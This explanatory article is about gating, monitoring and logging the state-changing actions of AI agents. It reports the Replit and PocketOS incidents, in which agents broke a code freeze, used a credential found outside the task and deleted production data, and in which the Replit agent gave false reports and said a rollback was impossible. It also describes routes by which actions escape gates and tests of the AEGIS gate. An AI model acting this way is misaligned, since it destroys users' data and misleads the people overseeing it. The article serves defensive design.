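# Gates on state-changing actions, independent monitoring and audit logs as controls on AI agents

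## AI agents that change things, and three ways to control them

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so its output can trigger actions. A person can ignore a chatbot's bad advice, but an agent with a database password can delete the customer records itself. People now let agents edit code, send messages and change live systems without watching each step. Engineers have three main ways to control these actions. A gate blocks an action until it is approved. Independent monitoring uses a channel that the agent cannot edit to show what the agent is doing. An audit log records what happened and who allowed it, so that somebody else can check afterwards.

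### From model output to a changed database row

A language model on its own produces only text. The ordinary software around it, called the *harness*, does everything else. The harness sends the model the conversation so far and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. A *tool call* is a request in the model's output, written in the agreed format, to use one of those tools.

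Suppose a customer asks a shop's support agent to cancel a subscription. The model generates a call to a tool named `run_sql`, with the argument `UPDATE subscriptions SET status = 'cancelled' WHERE id = 4182`. The call is only a string of characters, so nothing has changed yet. The harness parses the string and calls the function with that name, passing it the argument. The function connects to the database with a stored credential, typically a username and password that a developer put in a configuration variable. The database checks whether this credential is allowed to update the table. If it is, the database changes the row, records the change in its transaction log and returns a message such as "1 row updated". The harness adds that message to the conversation and runs the model again to generate a reply telling the customer that the subscription has ended.

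The `UPDATE` is a *state-changing action*, or mutation, because it changes a system outside the agent. A query that only read the row would not be one. The model received the customer's wishes once, at the start, as text in its input. Nothing later compares the action with those wishes unless someone has built a check into the harness or the database. The model also generates the closing message to the customer, which usually agrees with what the database returned but is not guaranteed to.

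### The Replit deletion of July 2025

Both gaps appeared in a widely publicized case. Replit is a browser-based service where people describe an app in ordinary language and an agent writes, tests and publishes it, a practice nicknamed "vibe coding". In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent about twelve days building an app on Replit and posted about it as he went.

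Lemkin was delighted with the first week. He then began to complain in posts that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data and reports, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). He declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change anything. The project's instruction file, `replit.md`, contained instructions for the agent to make no changes without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. Lemkin repeated the point in the chat. His company's account, SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, reports eleven warnings in capital letters.

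During the freeze, the agent ran a database query that seemed to return nothing, and then ran `npm run db:push`. Developers routinely use this command, which in projects of this kind usually changes the database's structure to match the one defined in the code and can drop tables in the process. Live records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies disappeared. The command could reach them because, according to heise online, Replit at that time used a single database for preview, testing and production.

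When Lemkin asked, the agent confirmed the deletion. It wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and, at his request, rated the severity of its actions at 95 out of 100, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. It also told him, falsely, that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. On 19 July Lemkin posted that he had tried the rollback and it had worked. Fortune reports that he recovered the data "manually", which fits poorly with his own post. The next day he tried to impose another freeze, and by his account the agent broke it within seconds. He also described a 4,000-record database of fictional people that the agent had created. The Register lists this among the agent's other errors and does not link it to the deletion.

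Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. NDTV reported that he promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem. He also announced several changes, the most important of which was separating the development and production databases. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database. In the agent's sessions, the variable that holds the database address points to the development copy, and the agent reads production data through a read-only replica. Changes to the database's structure reach production only when the user publishes the app. At that point Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test the app on a migrated copy, and waits for approval. Older apps that users had copied from one another could still share one database, even between live versions, until Replit shut those databases down in June 2026.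 The restriction covers only the production database that Replit manages, so the agent can presumably write to an outside database if the user pastes in its credentials.

The planning-only mode has changed more over time. Replit (2025) introduced it in the release notes of 5 September. According to Replit's *Plan Mode*, the user picks the mode from a menu, the agent answers questions and drafts task lists without touching code or data, and a "Start building" button returns it to normal work. SaaStr doubted from the outset that this would enforce a freeze, since a user who wants some work to continue has to leave the mode. By late 2026 Replit's documentation described planning "without a separate mode": the user asks for a plan in plain language, and should say so explicitly if no implementation is to follow. If no technical block enforces that instruction, it is again only a request in words,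 much like the freeze.

The Stack called the affair a storm in a teacup and thought "production" was a grand word for a quickly made pet project. It pointed out that Lemkin never published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. Replit's quick-start guide also already explained that a rollback reverses database changes. Lemkin partly conceded that the harm was limited. According to heise online, he described the project as a demo app, though one with real data in it, and put his loss at about 100 hours of work. The sceptics are right that the harm was small, but it stayed small because Replit kept backups that the agent's command did not destroy, and because Lemkin tried the rollback after the agent had told him it would fail.

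### An instruction is not a barrier, and a self-report is not evidence

Lemkin's freeze was text that the harness placed in the model's input, along with the code, the chat and the results of earlier tool calls. It presumably made forbidden actions less likely, but it did not block `npm run db:push` from reaching the database, and the credential worked just as well during the freeze as before it.

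Making violations less likely is a weak guarantee when an agent acts all day. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent respects a freeze in 99.9% of its tool calls and that the calls are independent. Over 1,000 calls, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Better models will raise the per-call rate, but longer tasks will offset some of the gain. The protection from separate databases does not depend on that rate. If an agent has no credential that can write to production, any data it destroys after misreading an empty query will be test data.

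The other lesson is that an agent's statements about its own work can be false. Over a few days, the agent reported that nearly all systems were working when they were not, confessed to a real deletion, and said a rollback was impossible when it was possible. Nothing in the wording distinguished the true statement from the false ones. SaaStr treats the rollback claim as deception. TechTarget quotes Masad's more mundane explanation, that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". Either way, the user was misinformed, and because the claim made the agent look worse than it was, a user who distrusted only flattering reports would still have believed it. Lemkin told Fortune that he would have challenged it had he known then what he learned later.

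The agent's confession deserves the same caution. When someone asked the model to explain its actions, it wrote that it had "panicked", and none of the press reports includes a log to check this against. The account of its motive, and of much of what it ran, is based on screenshots of its own messages.

### The three controls

A *mutation gate* is a checkpoint that a state-changing action must pass before it runs. The gate receives the proposed action with its actual arguments and returns one of three decisions: allow, deny, or escalate to someone with more authority. The decision can come from software that applies written rules (a *policy engine*), a separate model call (a *reviewer model*), or a person. The choice matters because people tire of answering prompts and begin to approve actions without checking them. A checkpoint is a gate only if the action cannot reach its target by another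 route. If a gate had stood between Replit's agent and the live database, `npm run db:push` would have waited until Lemkin answered.

This kind of gate has no settled name. "Write gate" and "approval gate" mean the same thing. The more common terms in product documentation are "permission prompt", "tool approval" and "human-in-the-loop approval", which fit only gates where a person decides. "Guardrail" is a looser term that writers use for gates, text filters and sometimes instructions in a prompt, the kind of control that failed in Lemkin's case.

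*Independent observability* is the ability to see what an agent did through a channel that the agent can neither alter nor switch off. It works during the action and in the moments after it. A database's own query log qualifies if the agent's credential cannot edit it, and so does a network proxy that the agent's traffic must pass through. A progress report written by the agent does not qualify, nor does a log file in a folder the agent can write to. Monitoring often comes too late for the first deletion but can still catch the second. An alarm on a sudden fall in the number of rows would have reached Lemkin without relying on the agent's own account.

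An *evidence log* is a record of proposed actions, decisions and outcomes, written as events happen so that someone other than the agent can check it afterwards. Monitoring data may show only that a database table disappeared at a certain minute. An evidence log also records who or what permitted the command, under which rule, and whether anyone was asked for approval. Its reader may have reason to doubt the people who kept it, so the log should be *tamper-evident*, meaning that any later alteration leaves a trace that a checker can find.

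### Older ideas behind the controls

Computer security researchers worked out most of this for human users half a century ago. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and had to assume that one of them might be hostile. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written by a consultant to the Air Force, described a *reference monitor*, which checks every reference a program makes to another program, to data or to a device against a list of what the user may do. The study set three requirements: the checking mechanism must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely.

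Anderson applied the test to a commercial machine of the day, the HIS 635 with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but it suspended that check whenever the operating system acted on the program's behalf, so the check did not always run. Treating the operating system as the checker did not help, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to test in full. Among today's agent gates, a short list of rules can meet the size requirement, but a reviewer model cannot, because it is itself a large language model.

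Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder turned such experience into eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. *Complete mediation* requires a check of authority on every access to every object, including during recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when people tend to switch checks off. They also advise suspicion of any design that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, as an "always allow" button does. Under *fail-safe defaults*, a system refuses anything that nobody has expressly permitted. This makes mistakes easier to notice, because they block legitimate work and someone soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions may let something through unnoticed.

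Saltzer and Schroeder were less enthusiastic about records. Some designers had proposed reliably recording break-ins instead of preventing them, much as a flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock at least shows damage after a theft. They observed that computer systems seldom used this idea because a clever attacker can undo both the logical damage and the internal record of it. An evidence log that the agent can alter has the same weakness.

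In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, described a model that combines controls on changing data with a protected record of the changes. They argued that military rules mainly guard against disclosure, while businesses worry about wrongful changes to their data through fraud or error. In their model, users can change important data only through *transformation procedures*, programs that someone has certified to take the data from one valid state to another. The person who certifies a procedure may not run it, and the system keeps a list of which user may run which procedure on which data. Every procedure must also write enough information to an append-only log for a reader to reconstruct the operation later. Separate verification procedures test whether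 the data are still in a valid state, much as an auditor checks that the books balance.

The model fits agents well, except that Clark and Wilson assumed a small set of procedures that people had examined in advance. An agent with a command line writes its own procedures, and a command such as `npm run db:push` looks harmless until someone works out what it will do to a particular database.

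## Which actions count as state-changing

Most of an agent's tool calls only look something up, and stopping all of them would make the agent useless, so a gate needs a way to pick out which calls to stop before they run. A workable definition counts a call as state-changing if it changes an outside system in a way that the system's owner, or the person the agent works for, might have wanted to refuse. Deleting a row, sending an email, making a payment and creating a user account all count, whatever the command is called and whatever the agent was trying to do. The definition leaves out changes that hardly anyone would refuse, such as a new line in a server's log. Almost every request adds one, so counting every change would be too broad.

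### Labels in HTTP, GraphQL and MCP

Programmers sorted requests this way long before there were agents. In HTTP, the protocol that browsers and most online services use, every request carries a method such as GET or DELETE. RFC 9110, the Internet Engineering Task Force's current standard for HTTP, defines a method as *safe* if the client neither requests nor expects any change on the server. GET, which fetches a page, is safe, while POST, PUT and DELETE are not.

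A separate property, *idempotence*, means that sending a request several times has the same intended effect as sending it once. IANA's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) Method Registry* (2014) lists DELETE as idempotent but not safe. The first request deletes the file, and repeating it has no further intended effect. A program can therefore retry an idempotent request after a lost connection, but the first attempt may still have done harm.

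HTTP marks some methods as safe so that automatic programs, such as search engine crawlers, can follow links without breaking anything. This works only if website owners keep dangerous actions off those methods, and in 2005 many had not. Google had just released Web Accelerator, which sped up browsing by loading links before the user clicked them. Some applications had put "delete this" behind an ordinary link, which sends a GET request. Willison (2005) warned in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs* that loading those links in advance could have the same effect as clicking every one. Loading the links early also bypassed JavaScript "are you sure?" prompts, which ran only when a person clicked.

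Willison, a web developer, at first defended the applications. The HTTP standard then said only that GET "SHOULD NOT" do anything but retrieve, which left room for exceptions. He changed his mind the same day, after commenters pointed out that malicious pages could exploit the same links. RFC 9110 now requires a site's owner to disable any unsafe action when it is requested with a safe method, and gives `page?do=delete` as its example.

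POST causes the opposite problem, because the IETF defines it so loosely that a POST request may delete an account or just run a search too long to fit in a web address. The IETF's *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025) proposed a new method, QUERY, for requests that carry a body but only read data, and http.dev's *HTTP Methods* now lists it as RFC 10008. Until services adopt QUERY, a gate that checks only the HTTP method has to treat many harmless searches as possible changes.

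GraphQL, a language programs use to request data from online services, separates a *query*, which only reads, from a *mutation*, which writes something and then reads back the result. Clients commonly send both by POST, so a gate has to parse the request body to tell them apart. The programmer Jordan Eldredge quotes the GraphQL specification's rule that only the top-level fields of a mutation may have side effects, and points out that a commonly recommended design breaks it. In that design, developers group operations such as `createUser` and `deleteUser` under a single field called `users`. A gate that checked only top-level field names against its rules would miss `deleteUser`.

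The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to tools. A *server* offers the tools, and a *client* inside the agent's harness calls them. Since March 2025, a server has been able to attach four hints to each tool.

| Hint | What it describes | Assumed if missing | What a client can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation prompt if true |
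| `destructiveHint` | Its changes can destroy things, not only add them | True | Show a warning if true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | False | Retry after a failure if true |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside systems or people | True | Check its output for untrusted content if true |

By default, a client is supposed to assume the worst about a tool with no hints, which follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. However, the maintainers report on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog that many servers provide no hints and that clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

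### Why the author's label is not enough

In all three systems, whoever built the tool also labels it. MCP does not prevent a server from declaring a tool read-only and then using it to delete the user's files. When contributors first discussed the labels, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wondered what a client could do with a label it could not trust. Another contributor, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore all labels from untrusted servers. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification tells clients to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a page of programmer documentation, goes further and tells clients never to base decisions about using a tool on an untrusted server's labels. According to the blog, however, most clients trust whatever the user has installed.

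Honest authors also get labels wrong, as the delete links of 2005 showed. Even an accurate label may be too coarse, because it describes a tool in general, while the danger often depends on a particular call's arguments or on the agent's other tools. The blog's example is a tool named `search_emails`, which is harmless in an agent that can only answer its user but risky in one that can also post to the web.

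The labels are still useful, because a false "destructive" label does much less harm than a false "read-only" one. A false "destructive" label only causes an unnecessary prompt, so a gate can accept that label from almost anyone. A false "read-only" label removes a check, so before acting on a "read-only" label, a gate needs support from something the tool's author does not control, such as a credential that cannot write. Similarly, according to the blog, a policy engine can use hints alongside other signals, but firm guarantees have to come from network controls or a *sandbox*, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach.

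### Four hard cases

Suppose an agent reads a customer's address from a database and then opens a web page whose URL contains that address. On the definition above, only the web request changes state, because it gives an outsider information that the customer and the company would have refused to share. The request looks like a read and is a GET, which HTTP classes as safe. But the website's operator can now find the address in the server's log, and no rollback will remove it.

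An attacker can arrange this deliberately. Willison has since coined the term *lethal trifecta* for an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally. Language models cannot reliably tell their user's instructions from instructions hidden in a web page or an email. The MCP blog describes a demonstration in which researchers put such instructions in a Google Calendar event, which an agent read through a calendar server and could act on with a tool that ran code. A gate that checks each call in isolation will miss such combinations. A better rule takes the session's history into account. For example, it could require approval for any tool that communicates externally once the agent has read private data.

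A read can also cost money. RFC 9110 mentions that clicking an advertisement often charges the advertiser's account, and still counts the request as safe because the person clicking did not ask for the charge. This sensibly divides responsibility between a browser and a server, but it doesn't help someone whose agent runs up a bill. If a database lookup costs five cents, one lookup hardly merits an approval prompt, while an agent that repeats it 10,000 times spends $500. The charge is a state change, and the natural control is a limit on total spending.

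A general interpreter is harder to classify. A tool that runs Python code can add two numbers, email the whole company or wipe a disk. A fixed label has to assume the worst of these, so a gate that follows it will interrupt the user even for simple arithmetic. Inspecting the code helps in simple cases, but it follows from Alan Turing's work in the 1930s that no method can determine, for every possible program, whether running it will delete a file. A short script can also download its real instructions after the check. It is more reliable to classify the action by what the program can reach. In a sandbox with no network connection and a disposable disk, Python cannot change anything outside, whatever the code. On a developer's laptop with passwords saved in configuration files, it can do nearly anything the developer can, and a standing rule that allows `python` there allows all of it.

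The command `git push` does not show who will see its effects or whether they can be reversed. Git is a system for tracking versions of code, and `git push` uploads new versions to a shared copy, called a repository. If the repository is private, colleagues see the upload and can reverse it. If it is public, strangers may copy a password in the code within minutes, and deleting the password afterwards does not remove their copies. On the hosting service Railway, a push can also start a new deployment of the live application, and Railway's *Changelog #0288* describes a switch that turns this on or off. A gate therefore has to check, at the time of the push, whether the repository is public and what it is connected to. Fixed hints in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) cannot express these conditions. An MCP interest group is considering whether the protocol should have annotations that a client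 evaluates at runtime.

### Reversible and irreversible changes

State-changing actions differ in how easily they can be undone. Editing a document that keeps its version history is a mild state change because the edit can be reversed. Sending an email is a smaller technical operation, but it usually can't be undone. A gate that treats the two alike will either require approval for too many edits or let too many emails through without it.

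Reversibility is also partly a design choice, since engineers can often add a way to undo an otherwise permanent action. With a *soft delete*, the system hides the data and schedules the real removal for later, and the owner can cancel until then. HTTP permits this because a DELETE request is only for detaching a resource from its address, and the server may either keep or erase the underlying data.

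A *snapshot* is a copy of a system at one moment. Restoring it undoes a deletion but also discards everything written since the snapshot was taken, so its value depends on its age. Its value also depends on whether the command that destroyed the original could reach the snapshot.

With *staged changes*, the system collects proposed modifications and shows their combined effect, but changes nothing until someone applies them. In Railway's dashboard, for instance, removing a database has no effect until the user presses "deploy". Replit's publishing step works the same way.

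These measures restore data, but they don't reverse what happened while it was missing. Customers may have gone elsewhere, and other programs may have acted on incomplete data. Undo periods also expire. Two days is long enough to notice that a company's main database disappeared on a working afternoon, but two days could easily pass before anyone missed an archive that staff open once a month.

### The PocketOS deletion of April 2026

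PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, an AI code editor, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found credentials that did not match. It set out to fix this by deleting a *volume*, the virtual disk on which a database keeps its files. PocketOS hosted its volumes on Railway.

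The agent needed a token, a string that grants access to Railway's systems, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account, and he complained that Railway had never warned him. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab answered that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the easiest way to create a token on the token page gave it more access than the work required.

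The agent used the token to send a single POST request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the service. The request contained a GraphQL mutation named `volumeDelete` and the identifier of the volume that held the production database. Crane says this took nine seconds.

Every label on this request was correct. The HTTP method was POST, the GraphQL keyword was `mutation`, and the operation's name included the word "delete". A simple gate could have caught the request by checking any of these labels, but Railway's API checked only that the token was valid and then ran the command. Abdelwahab explains that developers' deployment scripts had always relied on this behaviour.

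The agent did have written rules. When Crane asked for an explanation, it quoted one against destructive *git* commands that the user had not requested, and admitted that deleting a volume was far worse. It also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation deserves no more trust than the Replit agent's confession. The rule's wording is still instructive, because it covered only *git* and the agent deleted the volume with a different tool.

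The deletion took place on Friday 24 April 2026. Crane wrote in a post that it happened "yesterday afternoon", and Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*, dates that post to 25 April. Crane also says that the deletion happened on a Friday and that 23 April was the day before it.

The volume's backups seemed to be gone too. Crane quoted Railway's documentation, which states that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. He restored the service from a three-month-old copy. When people arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of his newest customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment company Stripe was still billing them. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway could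 not tell him whether it could recover the data.

The deleted data could be recovered. On 27 April Crane announced that Railway's chief executive had told him the data were back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps separate off-site backups for disasters, and that the deletion had only made the customer's own backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Early accounts of permanent loss are therefore out of date, including the AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, which reports significant data loss and a 30-hour outage. The outage figure also looks like a misreading, because in Crane's post 30 hours is how long he had waited for an answer about recovery, and by then his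 customers were working again, with gaps in their records.

Crane had left a powerful key where an agent could find it, but he could hardly have guessed from Railway's dashboard what that key would do. Baba Aissa reports that many people online still blamed Crane himself.

### One deletion, two sets of rules

When someone deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard, they received an email with a link to restore it and had 48 hours to do so. Deleting the same volume through the API allowed no time to reverse it, because the safeguard was part of the dashboard rather than the delete operation. Web Accelerator similarly bypassed JavaScript prompts in 2005.

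Another customer had already lost data through the same gap. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a user had two volumes attached to one database at the same location, which kept the database from starting. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes how the user deleted one with `volumeDelete`, then realised it held the production data. A Railway employee replied on the company's forum that the deletion was immediate and permanent, that the API documentation said so, and that the 48 hours applied only to the dashboard. But when Crane reported the PocketOS deletion, Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, answered that such a thing "1000% shouldn't be possible".

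Nothing in the forum thread suggests that the earlier user got anything back. Since Railway did recover PocketOS's volume, "permanent" may have meant only that customers could not undo the deletion themselves.

Railway closed the gap within about a week. Volumes deleted through the API now go through the same 48-hour soft delete, and Railway delays the deletion of their backups too. Crane had asked instead for a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete on its own, and suggested typing the volume's name or approving by text message. Typing the name would be a poor choice, because an agent can do that as easily as a person. A text message would be a real gate if the agent could not read the phone. Unlike such a gate, the soft delete still lets the database go offline at once, leaving customers at the rental desk without a booking. But it does not depend on anyone paying attention before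 the command runs. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, so even a one-hour window would have saved his data.

Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's own MCP server, which gives agents a fixed set of tools and uses short-lived tokens. Abdelwahab's claim that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong. The PocketOS agent bypassed the tools Railway had designed for agents, and another agent could do the same if it found a broad token in a file.

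The fix also caused confusion. In August 2026, a user who had moved a database to another region tried to delete the old volume. The command-line tool reported that the volume was deleted, and the API returned `true`, but the volume still appeared in every list. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon describes repeating the deletion through both routes, trying again after attaching the volume to a new service, and then filing a bug report. Railway's support bot explained that the first deletion had worked and that the volume was still in its 48-hour waiting period. The dashboard could not show this because it displays each volume on its service's card, and this volume was no longer attached to a service.

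The volume cost only about two cents a month, and the repeated deletions did no damage. But an agent could draw the same wrong conclusion from the same reply, and its next attempt might be more harmful than repeating the deletion. The user proposed a message stating that the volume is queued for deletion and retained for 48 hours. HTTP already has a status code for this, 202 ("Accepted"), which a server can return when a deletion will probably succeed but has not happened yet.

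## Where the gate sits and how it is enforced

Engineers can put a check at several points between the prompt and the resulting database change. According to the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), the check's position determines which operations are visible to it and which effects it can block.

Suppose the shop's support agent should cancel subscription 4182 but leaves `WHERE id = 4182` off the end of its SQL command. The command is still valid, but it cancels every subscription in the table.

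| Place | What a check there has to work with | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The conversation | Any call the model makes anyway |
| Harness | The call, the user's request and all earlier calls | Whatever a program does after the harness has started it |
| Gateway | The call, plus any context the harness passes on | Local commands, local files and direct network connections |
| Credential | The operation and the resource | Harm within the key's permissions, and any other key the agent finds |
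| Target system | The real data and the effect on it | Actions on other systems |

### What each place offers

A rule in the prompt, such as "never run an update without a WHERE clause", cannot stop a faulty command once the model has written it, as the Replit and PocketOS cases showed. Ariel Assaraf, who runs the software monitoring company Coralogix, gives another example in Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*. Because of a wrong setting, a Gemini agent taking part in a closed security exercise could reach the internet. It got into three live systems outside the exercise before it noticed the error and stopped. Assaraf has a commercial interest in the argument because his company builds controls for agents, but the missing controls he lists are standard: network isolation, a list of permitted targets, narrow credentials and an independent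 check before each action.

A gate has access to the most context when it sits in the harness. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a proposed specification for agent gates, points out that code inside the agent's own program can read the user's original request, the whole conversation and the agent's memory. A check there could detect that a customer asked to cancel one subscription but the command cancels all of them. However, a gate in the harness is easier to bypass than one on a separate server, because a bug, a wrong setting or a library that nobody connected to the gate can let a tool call skip it. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) accordingly describes the coverage of such wrappers as "best-effort".

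A gateway is a separate server between the harness and the tools. The developer gives the harness the gateway's address in place of the tools' addresses, and the rest of the agent's code stays the same. If the gateway crashes, tool calls fail, which is safer than letting them through unchecked. A check in the harness may block or allow calls when it fails, depending on its configuration. But unless the harness also sends the conversation, the gateway receives only the SQL command and may lack the context showing that the customer wanted only one cancellation. It also receives only calls that use the tool protocol, so shell commands and direct database connections bypass it.

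Companies that rent an agent running on the vendor's servers don't control the harness or the network. Errico argues that vendors should let these customers attach their own check, and that the vendor's software must wait for the check's result before it runs the tool. If the tool can start while the check is still running, the check is only monitoring.

A *scoped credential* works only for named operations on named resources, usually for a short time. The target system enforces these limits by rejecting any request the credential does not cover, whatever route the request took. The shop could give its agent a credential that can change only the `status` column of the subscriptions table. The agent could not then drop the table or read card numbers, but the faulty command would still run, because it changes only that column. Many databases can also restrict a credential to one customer's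 rows, so that the same mistake would cancel only that customer's subscriptions.

The target system has the best information about consequences. A database can work out that a command would change 52,000 rows and refuse it before making the change permanent. In the PocketOS case, the request named the volume only by an identifier. In a message quoted in Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’*, the agent wrote that it had not checked whether several environments shared that volume. A harness or gateway could not have determined this from the request either, but Railway could look up what the volume was attached to. A check in the target also covers changes made by people and ordinary scripts. However, the owner of every target has to build the check, and the agent's user usually can't.

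Some engineers add a check in the operating system's kernel, the core software that every program on a machine must go through to open a file or a network connection. The check is very hard to bypass, but it has access to little information about what an action means. When an agent emails a customer list, for example, the kernel registers only that a program connected to an address and wrote some bytes, which are often encrypted. Errico concludes that a kernel check can enforce fixed prohibitions, such as a ban on certain addresses or folders, but cannot determine whether an action fits the user's request.

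### Routes around a gate

Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026), in *guardscope*, listed 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect and worked out which of them eight arrangements of gates would check. A plain gateway checks only one, tool calls sent over HTTP. A gate in the harness checks five, and a kernel check could in principle reach 13. Five routes escape every arrangement except the kernel check. These include a background program that keeps running after the approved call has returned and a job that the agent schedules on the machine to run later. Putting a gateway behind a harness gate therefore leaves these routes unchecked, although it gives the checks more information.

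They then ran 15 fixed actions through real products while a sensor in the kernel recorded what happened. With a harness gate and a gateway together, the gates checked all seven tool calls. The other eight actions, which included file writes, new processes and direct network connections, took effect without any check. ActPlane, the kernel product they tested, did much worse than a kernel gate could in theory. It checked seven actions and blocked one of them. It missed the other eight, including all seven tool calls, because it had no hooks in the places needed to catch them.

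The 15 actions covered only four of the 15 routes, and because the researchers chose the actions, the proportions don't show how often real agents take each route. "Checked" means only that a gate made a decision, which could have been a bad one. Still, the result is a reason to be careful with product descriptions, because a vendor can truthfully claim that its gateway checks every call it receives while half of the agent's actions never pass through it.

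*aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a gateway of this type, lists three ways to close the routes around it, from weakest to strongest. The weakest is a program that reads the agent's configuration and reports an error if the agent still has built-in shell, file or web tools alongside the gateway. The next is to run the agent in a closed network whose only exit is the gateway, with no access to the host machine's files. The strongest is to keep every secret, such as a password, on the gateway. The agent writes a placeholder where the secret would go, and the gateway fills in the real one only after approving the call. A tool that bypasses the gateway can still run, but it has no secrets to use.

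This last measure comes closest to the old requirement that a reference monitor check every access. It works only if the agent can't reach any other keys, such as the token in the PocketOS case.

### AEGIS, a gate in the harness

AEGIS is an open-source gate from March 2026 that intercepts tool calls in the harness (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026). It works with 14 agent frameworks. A developer adds two lines to the agent's program, and when the program starts, those lines modify the libraries that communicate with the model. Whenever the model's reply contains a tool call, the modified library holds the call and sends the tool's name and arguments to a separate service for a decision. Yuan and colleagues call that service a gateway, but the tool call does not travel through it, because the harness runs the tool itself after receiving the decision.

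The first of the service's three stages, extraction, collects the text in a call's arguments. An attacker might bury a harmful command several levels down in nested lists, where a simple check would not look. AEGIS collects up to 10,000 pieces of text, down to 32 levels, and marks the call as suspicious if anything is left over.

AEGIS then scans the collected text for 22 patterns in seven categories, including SQL injection, dangerous shell commands, paths to password files and personal data. It gives more weight to the arguments than to the tool's name, so a harmless name does not protect a call that contains `DROP TABLE`. This avoids some of the problems with labels supplied by a tool's own author.

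The last stage applies the owner's policies. The paper's sample policy refuses any database query containing words such as INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE or DROP. As printed, it matches only capital letters, but databases also accept these commands in lower case. A query containing `drop table` would therefore pass this policy, and the scan would have to stop it.

The service then returns one of three decisions. In the paper's simplified code, a call that violates a policy gets "block", a call that violates none but looks high-risk gets "pending", and everything else gets "allow". In its examples, AEGIS allows a query for the names and emails of 50 customers and blocks a query with `DROP TABLE audit_log` attached. It holds `kubectl delete pod`, which shuts down one running piece of a service, for a person to review. While a call is pending, the agent stops completely, and the harness checks for the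 reviewer's answer every two seconds for up to five minutes. The paper does not specify what happens if nobody has answered by then, though a careful owner would want the call refused.

Yuan and colleagues report that AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in their test. It also blocked six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), all of them ordinary database queries containing the word OR, which matched one of its SQL injection patterns. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds and the 99th percentile was 23.1 milliseconds. The service ran locally, and a distant server would add to the delay, but users would not notice the difference because a model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to reply.

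AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in the test, but even if those attacks were a random sample, a miss rate of about 6% would still be possible at the usual 95% confidence level. A system that misses 6% of attacks has a 0.94^48, or about 5%, chance of blocking 48 attacks picked at random. The uncertainty is far larger for particular kinds of attack. The test included only two attempts to send data out, and by the same calculation, blocking both leaves a miss rate of up to 78% possible.

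The sample was not random either. The researchers who wrote the patterns also chose the attacks, taking them from published collections of known techniques. A real attacker whose first attempt fails will try different wording. The harmless calls the paper lists are mainly database reads, file reads, API requests and text processing. A gate's hardest job is to let legitimate changes through while stopping harmful ones, and an owner can learn little about that from a sample made up largely of reads.

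Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, tested a similar gate, the Open Agent Passport, by offering a $5,000 bounty to anyone who could get an agent to take a forbidden action. Under a permissive policy, attackers talked the model into it 74.6% of the time. Under a restrictive policy, none of 879 attempts succeeded. This is much better evidence than 48 attacks chosen by the tester, although many of the attempts probably came from the same people trying similar things. A restrictive policy can also reach zero by refusing nearly everything, so readers also need to know how many legitimate actions it refused. The median delay was 53 milliseconds.

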